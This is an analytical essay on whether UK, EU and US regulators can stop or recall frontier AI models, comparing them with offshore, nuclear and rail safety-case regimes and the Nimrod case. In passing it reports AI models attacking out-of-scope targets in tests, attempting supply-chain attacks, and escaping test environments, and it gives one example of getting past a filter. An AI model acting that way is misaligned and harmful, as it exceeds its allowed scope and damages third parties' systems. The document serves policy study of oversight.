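If no new law is coming soon, the general duties in the 1974 Act are an obvious piece of existing law to consider. Section 3 covers how an employer's undertaking affects people other than its employees, and it is not limited to particular industries. The Act covers Great Britain, and ministers need an Order in Council to extend it further, as they have done for offshore installations.

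No court seems to have applied section 3 to an AI developer, so how it would apply is a matter of inference. Google DeepMind employs many people in London and would struggle to deny that it conducts an undertaking there. If it released a medical chatbot that recommended dangerous doses, the case against it would be fairly conventional. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, which they must run safely. But it would be hard to argue that a company conducts its undertaking in Britain when it trains a model in the US and releases it from there.

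Section 3 protects only health and safety, so it does not cover stolen data or lost money. A court might or might not apply it to misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist, not the company, had put people at risk. The prosecutor could answer that, under *EGS*, exposing people to the risk is enough.

Local councils, not HSE, enforce health and safety law in most offices. A council environmental health officer, whose usual work includes inspecting restaurant kitchens, could therefore be responsible for enforcing the duty at a frontier AI laboratory in a London office block.

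### Could a cyber attack justify a prohibition notice?

A prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury, which can include harm to a person's mental condition but not a stolen database.

Some cyber attacks injure people. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, was one of the factors in a patient's death. So a model likely to attack hospital systems could probably meet the test in principle.

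An inspector would have to explain how the model, with the safeguards it actually has, might seriously injure someone. That is much harder to establish than the danger from a corroded staircase. On appeal, the developer could bring later expert evidence, as Chevron did. The notice must also bind whoever controls the activity. If the model runs on American servers and American staff control it, a British inspector may have nobody to serve the notice on.

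### What the other regulators could order

At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly. Three sets of powers come closest to giving authorities control over a model.

| Regulator | Strongest orders | What must be wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Stop using personal data; fine of up to £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover | A breach of data protection law |
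| Ofcom, for online safety | Fine of up to £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue; Ofcom can also ask a court to block the service in the UK | A service covered by the Online Safety Act has failed in its duties, for example over illegal content |
| Financial Conduct Authority and Bank of England | Directions to a critical supplier, or a ban on its serving financial firms | The government has designated the supplier, and it has broken the regulators' requirements |

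The ICO came close to stopping a chatbot in October 2023, when it issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat, because it thought the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its My AI feature. A final notice could have required Snap to withdraw the feature from UK users until it carried out an adequate assessment. Snap produced a better assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without issuing a final notice. This was a little like an offshore regulator directing a company to revise its safety case, except that the subject was privacy and the product was already available.

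The ICO was "monitoring" the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in August 2026, according to ITPro. If a model broke into a database of personal information, the ICO could investigate. But it would need a breach of data protection law, and a model does not breach that law just by having a dangerous capability.

Ofcom's power to seek a blocking order is the nearest thing in UK law to a power to switch off a model for British users. Ofcom can use it only if a service has breached its duties, which mostly concern illegal content and children. The new powers over chatbots may bring more services under those duties, but complying with them would not prevent a chatbot from being very good at hacking.

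Britain has no AI-specific financial regulation, so financial regulators rely on existing rules, according to The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'*. Those rules mainly bind financial firms. The regime for critical suppliers could apply directly to an AI company, but CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* reported that the government had not designated any suppliers by January 2026. A parliamentary committee urged the government to designate critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Even then, a ban would protect only the financial sector, because the company could still sell the same model to everyone else.

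Ministers have one much broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities, presumably including running a particular AI model in Britain. An emergency must be happening or about to happen, it must threaten serious damage, for example to health services or the energy supply, and existing law must be inadequate to deal with it. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The power gives some support to Narayan's claim that the government could act quickly, but no government has ever used it, and a worrying test result would be unlikely to qualify as an emergency.

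### GPT-6 Astra and an equivalent oil platform

OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. It had already concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework, as it explained when setting out the safeguards such a model needs. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulated tests, a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

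The report appeared 25 days after the rollout began, but OpenAI probably knew about the behaviour before release. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the system card, a safety document OpenAI published at launch, described similar findings by independent evaluators.

OpenAI could also give reasons for going ahead. In its own tests in browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, according to its safety overview (OpenAI). AISI had also tested the model without its cyber safeguards, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the released version would behave like this.

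Suppose HSE's specialists ran a similar test on the imaginary gas platform. They simulated its control system with the emergency shutdown switched off, and in 29% of runs the system released gas towards a neighbouring installation.

| | AISI and Astra | Offshore regulator and the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Advise OpenAI, or ask it to wait | Refuse to accept the safety case, so the platform cannot operate |
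| After the start | Publish the findings and warn ministers | Direct a revision and suspend the case if the new version is unacceptable, or prohibit operation if the safety measures are insufficient |
| Risk of serious injury | Ask OpenAI to withdraw the model | An inspector can stop the activity at once |
| The company refuses | No offence | Prosecution |

None of the regulators in the earlier table had obvious grounds for stopping Astra either. The tests were simulations, so no real person lost data or came to harm, and a financial ban would have required the government to designate OpenAI first.

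The offshore regulator would not necessarily close the platform. A test with the shutdown system off mainly shows how much depends on that system. The regulator would then ask how often the shutdown fails, whether someone could disable it, and what else would stop the gas. If the operator had good answers, the regulator might accept its safety case with few changes.

OpenAI's answers about its safeguards may have been as good as those of the platform's operator. But the operator would have to give its answers to the regulator and wait for a decision before producing any gas, whereas OpenAI could decide for itself whether its answers were good enough. AISI could not have delayed the release if it had disagreed.

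## Powers over AI developers in EU and US law

A developer can legally refuse to let the UK's AISI test its model, but if it refuses the European Commission, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and in an emergency it may be able to keep one off the market. But a company doesn't need approval before it releases a model in Europe. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that mostly penalise frontier developers for failing to publish their safety plans, follow them or report incidents.

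### The companies the EU can act against

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies often build into their own products. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must generally keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

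The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55 (reproduced by activeMind.legal), their developers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields. A developer therefore deals with one regulator rather than 27 national ones. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but PPC Land reports that they will apply only from August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025.

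### From a question to a recall

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request the documents that a developer has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The developer remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers write them.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

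The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, specifies that the Commission can request a model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training), and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. But Articles 91 and 92 do not expressly allow the AI Office to arrive unannounced at a company's offices, the way an HSE inspector can at a factory.

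Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

| Measure | Extra condition |
|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 (documentation, copyright, and an EU representative for foreign companies) | None |
| Mitigate a risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |

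The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a new safeguard, but not before it requests a recall, which is the more severe measure. ONR's power to revoke a nuclear site licence is similar, in that statute sets no grounds for using it either. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would probably want an evaluation before recalling a major model anyway.

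The power in the first row does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. If a developer's risk assessment was poor, the Commission could not use that power to request a better one. It would have to evaluate the model and request mitigation, fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or argue that the problem justified restricting the model.

A "request" under the AI Act is stronger than the word suggests, because a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine. An offshore operator that keeps producing after a suspension also faces punishment only afterwards, since HSE can't shut down the platform remotely. But the operator commits a crime and its managers could go to prison, whereas the AI Act fines only the company.

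The AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The binding commitment is a little like an accepted safety case under the UK's offshore regulations, which the operator must follow under regulation 28. The Commission can reopen proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitment or supplied misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

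#### Stopping a release in an emergency

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission its nearest equivalent to a prohibition notice. Before it opens fine proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds a breach of the Act on a first look at the evidence.

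A British inspector can issue a prohibition notice over a risk of serious personal injury, even if nobody has broken the law. So if a developer had followed every rule and its model was still dangerous, the British test would be easier to meet than the EU one. The EU test covers more kinds of harm, though. An attack that destroyed a bank's records without injuring anyone might meet it.

The Commission's power to keep a model off the market by interim order may be open to challenge. The implementing regulation rests on articles of the AI Act that let the Commission set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. Neither those articles nor Article 93 mentions such an order, so a developer could argue that the Commission may not give itself this power in procedural rules. PPC Land described the draft regulation as creating no new substantive obligations, which is hard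 to reconcile with a power to block a release. Disobeying an interim order is also not a listed ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the developer for the underlying breach instead.

I still expect most developers would obey an emergency order, because ignoring it while they argued about its legal basis would be a big risk to their European business.

#### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields reads this as the turnover of the whole corporate group. The developer must have intentionally or negligently:

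- breached the relevant rules of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or given a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93; or
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It then decides the fine itself, whereas a UK safety regulator has to persuade a criminal court. The developer can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to cancel or reduce the fine, but the Court can also increase it. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

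### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of getting the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so he is more likely to have seen the letters.

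One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. The other set, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title may matter because the Commission distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems, but any answer it gives must be accurate. For general-purpose models, Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the developer to answer, so ignoring the letter would have been unwise.

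The Commission's tone became harsher in September. Asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

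On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its earlier questions.

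Virkkunen told the journalists that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. So the Commission seems to have used only its mildest power in its first three months. That is not surprising for a new regulator, and ONR and ORR also usually begin with advice. But developers released several frontier models in those months, while the Commission was still working out what had gone wrong with earlier ones.

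It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubted the Act applied to an agent that broke out of an internal test. A Commission official said it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This reading is sensible as policy, because an agent's attack does the same harm to the people whose servers it hits whether or not its developer has started selling it. If a court disagreed, the EU would have the same gap as Britain, where no regulator was clearly responsible for dealing with the attack on Hugging Face.

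### How close the model report comes to a safety case

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't explain in detail how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides much of that detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

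Under the Code, a signatory writes a safety framework covering all its models. In it, the signatory must set and justify criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses them and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then explains the result to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report specific to that model.

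The report must contain more than a model card, to which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares it. A model card is the document that developers commonly publish with a new model to describe it and give its test results. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including what safety margin it has left. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead.

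This contains most of what Buhl and colleagues look for in a safety case. The model is the scope, the framework's criteria are the objectives, the test results and outside evaluators' reports are the evidence, and the justification is the argument.

Suppose a developer concludes that its new model is safe to release because a filter blocks requests for help with cyber attacks. In its report, the developer would have to explain how dangerous the model would be without the filter, how often attackers got past the filter in tests, and why the remaining risk was acceptable. It should also mention that the argument would fail if somebody stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

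The biggest difference from the offshore regime is who sets the standard. An oil company has to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable and cannot substitute its own test, whereas a signatory to the Code writes its own acceptance criteria. The signatory has to justify those criteria and use the state of the art, but it still has much more freedom than the oil company.

#### Nobody has to accept the report

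The signatory itself judges whether the risks are acceptable and decides whether to release the model, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also explains. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it, and the signatory does not have to wait for a reply.

The Code normally requires the report by the time of release, but the signatory may submit it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report with the main justification. The signatory must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before release and show it to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office could therefore have as little as a week with a new framework before the model is released, compared with at least six months for an offshore safety case.

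The EU has something like acceptance for the Code as a whole. Under Article 56 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the AI Office and the AI Board assess whether a code covers the Act's duties, and the Commission can approve it for the whole EU. This is like HSE approving a template for safety cases, then letting each operator decide whether it had filled in the template properly.

The report is still backed by legal powers, unlike the filing that Buhl and colleagues describe as a first step. If the AI Office finds the argument unconvincing, it can ask for the underlying tests, run its own, and ask the Commission to act. All of this would probably happen while people were using the model.

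It is also uncertain how much legal protection a good report provides. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that following the Code gives a developer a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume it has complied with the Act. But the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 55 reserves the formal presumption for developers that meet future European technical standards. The AI Office may act as CSET expects in practice, but a signatory could still breach the Act. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

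### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control in a way that could kill more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious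 injury.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by asking a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a model, however bad the published report is. The attorney general might seek an injunction under California's general law on unfair business practices, but the case would be hard to win against a company that had published everything SB 53 requires.

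The duty to follow the framework comes closest to a British safety case regime. A developer that promises outside testing of every new model and then skips it breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. But no official can reject a framework for promising too little, so companies have a reason to keep it vague. SB 53 partly counters this by listing subjects the framework must cover, and critics can see when a company has said little about them because the framework is published.

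New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large frontier developers from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

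New York nearly banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators passed a bill containing the ban in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law left the ban out. The ban would have made an unsafe release illegal in itself, just as section 3 of the 1974 Act makes it illegal for an employer to expose the public to danger. It would not have created a permissioning regime, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the state could have objected only afterwards.

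Two other California bills concern the people who check developers' work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits by injured people. The original version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. Neither bill, as introduced, included a power to stop a model. If a developer disputes a flaw that an auditor finds in its safety argument, somebody else needs the authority to act on the finding.

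Illinois legislators have taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill under which AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, notify the authorities of incidents and shield whistleblowers.

### Could federal law override the states?

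Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law by passing a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency can cancel a state law.

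Lawsuits may still influence state legislators. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending and before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had reasons other than the lawsuits to change the law.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. In its original form, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

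On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. States could then keep laws that protected people more than the federal law, but not weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. It also describes a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to let the federal government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That would be a much bigger change than anything in the state laws.

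### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing, though Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, California could seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI ignored its own safety framework. If OpenAI dismissed the auditor it had promised to appoint, it would break its promise to the president, but that alone would not be illegal.

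The accord might still do some good. An auditor inside the company could see problems that outsiders miss, and a president can put pressure on a company without a statute. But that pressure is a poor basis for a safety argument, because it depends on who is president and what they want from the company at the time.

### What a €20 billion developer could pay

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and, for simplicity, that a euro is worth a dollar. The developer releases a new frontier model without properly assessing its systemic risks, and does not publish the report that California and New York require. The authorities seek the maximum fine.

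In the EU, the fine could reach €600 million, which is 3% of €20 billion and far above the €15 million alternative. In California, the missing report is one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. New York could also seek $1 million, or $3 million if the developer had broken the law before.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | 11 days |
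| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |

California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the EU's maximum. The two laws also treat smaller companies differently. The EU's maximum for any developer with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, which could be a very large share of a small company's income. California's main duties do not apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

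British safety fines fall between the EU and California penalties. The operator of the imaginary gas platform paid £1.2 million, or 0.6% of its £200 million turnover. The same share of the developer's turnover would be €120 million, a fifth of the EU maximum and 120 times the California penalty for one violation.

These two fines don't show that the EU punishes companies five times as harshly as Britain. The €600 million is a maximum, and the Commission might impose far less, while the £1.2 million is what a judge might order after a discount for a guilty plea. The fines are also for different failings, since the gas company had exposed its contractors to a possible explosion and the developer had failed to assess and report risks.

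Under the state laws, even the highest penalty for one violation is too small to matter to a large developer, which might spend more than $1 million on writing and following a good framework. If large developers comply with SB 53, it is probably more because they fear bad publicity, penalties for repeated violations, or a stricter law if this one fails.

### The powers compared

The table covers powers on paper, including some that no regulator has used. The UK AI column refers to general law.

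| Power | Nuclear | Offshore | Rail | UK AI | EU AI | US states (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission before operation | Yes: site licence and later permissions | Yes: acceptance of the safety case | Yes: certificate or authorisation | No | No approval needed | No |
| Order revision | Yes: licence conditions or an improvement notice | Yes: direction to revise the safety case | Only if safety law has changed; otherwise an improvement notice | No power over a model's safety case | The Commission can request mitigation after an evaluation | No express power |
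| Suspend | ONR can direct an operation to stop while the licence continues | Yes: suspension of the safety case | No power to suspend a certificate | No | The Commission can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| Stop at once | Yes: direction or prohibition notice | Yes: regulation 26 or a prohibition notice | Yes: prohibition notice | Only for a risk of serious personal injury, and untested for a model | Interim order, if urgent and there seems to be a breach; legal basis uncertain | No express power |
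| Fine or prosecute the company | Prosecution; unlimited fine | Prosecution; unlimited fine | Prosecution; unlimited fine | Only for breaching general law, such as the 1974 Act or data protection law | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, or $3m for later violations in New York |
| Prosecute an individual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only under general law | No | Not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act |

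## Which benefits of a safety case depend on enforcement

In Britain and the United States, no official has to accept a frontier AI developer's safety case before the model is released. How much this matters depends on what people expect the safety case to achieve. A company may learn something from writing one even if nobody else reads it, but the company is much less likely to cancel a profitable release over a weakness that nobody else knows about.

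### Six claimed benefits

Buhl and colleagues claim that safety cases have several benefits, some for companies that write them voluntarily and some for regulators. The table shows which benefits need only the document and which require somebody to have power over the company.

| Claimed benefit | Without any power | Only with a power |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing weak reasoning | The company may spot a gap when it writes out its argument | Making the company look for gaps it would rather not find |
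| Flexibility | The company can choose the tests and safeguards that suit its model | Rejecting a poor choice |
| Placing the burden on the developer | The developer does the work of explaining | Keeping the model off the market if the explanation fails |
| Informing release decisions | Managers get a single assessment instead of a pile of test results | Stopping a release that managers want anyway |
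| Building trust | Outsiders can examine whatever the company shares | Checking what it holds back |
| Informing regulators | Officials learn how willing companies manage risk | Getting the document from an unwilling company, and punishing false statements |

Exposing weak reasoning is the benefit that depends least on the law. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause serious harm. The developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. Another employee who reads this can object that a year is too long to rely on the same tests. If the developer had published only its test results, that employee might never have noticed the assumption.

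But the company has to want objections to its safety case. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists "making the implicit explicit" as a benefit of safety cases, and warns that they can become a paper exercise or that the wrong people may produce them.

Flexibility also exists without a regulator, since a company that writes a voluntary safety case can use any method it likes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them. Without this oversight, a developer could choose the tests its model was most likely to pass, and the public might not benefit from the flexibility.

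Safety case regimes in other industries often combine broad goals with specific rules, as Wilkinson, a risk consultant, points out in a reply to the engineer Nancy Leveson's critique of safety cases. Wilkinson adds that Lord Cullen recommended both after Piper Alpha.

Keeping the burden of proof on the developer depends almost completely on enforcement. An offshore operator has to persuade the regulator before its platform can operate. An AI developer that publishes a weak voluntary safety case can still release the model, so in practice the burden shifts to whoever thinks the model is dangerous.

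A safety case can inform a release decision even if no law requires one, provided the managers have not already made up their minds. Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team inside the company write the case, another review it, and the leadership then decide. This could work well in a company whose leaders are willing to wait.

Customers and governments can also place some trust in a safety case if independent experts have checked it. For safety cases to inform regulators, the law needs to go a little further and make submission compulsory, but it doesn't have to give regulators the power to stop anything. Buhl and colleagues think regulators could use what they learn to write rules for less advanced models.

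### The argument that a safety case needs a power behind it

The case for enforcement goes roughly like this:

1. A company that writes a safety case gains if the case concludes that its system is safe enough.
2. Reviewers can correct the resulting bias only if they can see the evidence and are competent to judge it.
3. What the reviewers find will change the decision only if somebody can refuse to let the activity go ahead.
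4. So without a power to refuse, the safety case may only justify a decision that the company has already made.

Buhl and colleagues accept much of this argument, though they don't set it out themselves. They warn that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases unless a capable body reviews the cases, and they call this a core lesson from other industries. Schuett and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Buhl paper, assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

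The claim about the author's incentives is weaker when the company would suffer most of the damage. An oil platform's owner does not want it to explode, so it has a good reason to want an honest safety case. AI developers have less reason to want one. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, while the developer keeps the revenue from everyone else who uses the model.

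Incentives also differ within an organisation. The people who would die in an accident want the safety case to be right, so it matters whether they help write it.

The claim about reviewers seems right, but it does not by itself show that legal powers are needed. AISI has competent staff, and most of the big developers voluntarily let it test their models. A reviewer inside the company might have even better access. With a legal power, though, access continues even when the company would prefer to end it.

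### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

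BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod's safety case with the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team responsible for the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

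The Nimrod's safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session, when about 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have examined an aircraft wrote long documents about it and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the argument. The people writing safety cases set out to show that the equipment was safe, the answer the customer or designer wanted, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

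This is good evidence for the first two steps of the argument, because the authors leaned towards a favourable conclusion and the reviewers failed to correct them. QinetiQ's role also shows that calling a reviewer independent is not enough.

The Nimrod is weaker evidence that a safety case needs a regulator who can reject it, because the MOD owned the aircraft and could have grounded it at any time. The MOD seems to have lacked someone with the knowledge, independence and authority to judge that the aircraft should be grounded.

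The reforms tried to provide this. In the statement *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new airworthiness authority under a senior officer. The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator of air safety in defence, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. Haddon-Cave had recommended that it cover all three services and report directly to one of the MOD's most senior officials. It was therefore independent of the teams that bought and ran the aircraft, but it was still part of defence.

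Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable, but to rename them "risk cases", shorten them, and give the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major role in writing them. He also wanted the armed forces or the regulator to write them, instead of industry, and the regulator to own the main one for each aircraft. Under the civilian approach, the duty holder owns the case. Giving ownership to the regulator limits the manufacturer's influence, but a regulator that has written a safety case may find it hard to admit that the case is wrong.

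A stronger regulator does not necessarily prevent paper safety. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash heard many of the same complaints about the railways, which already had a legal scheme for accepting safety cases. Major Holden, a former inspector of railways, told the inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The nuclear industry has had a similar problem under ONR, and the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended returning safety cases to their original purpose as documents for duty holders.

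### Cheap objections and expensive ones

Reviewers often change a company's plans without having the power to stop them, so the step of the argument about refusal is too strong. For example, a reviewer might find that attackers can get past a model's cyber filter by splitting a request into several harmless-looking parts. If the developer can fix this in an afternoon, it probably will, because a better filter is also good for business.

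Suppose the reviewer concludes that no available filter is good enough, and that the developer should wait six months. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. It will look much harder for reasons to disagree, and if the reviewer has no power, weak reasons will be enough. Enforcement matters most for the objections that would most damage the developer's business, and these are likely to include many of the most important ones.

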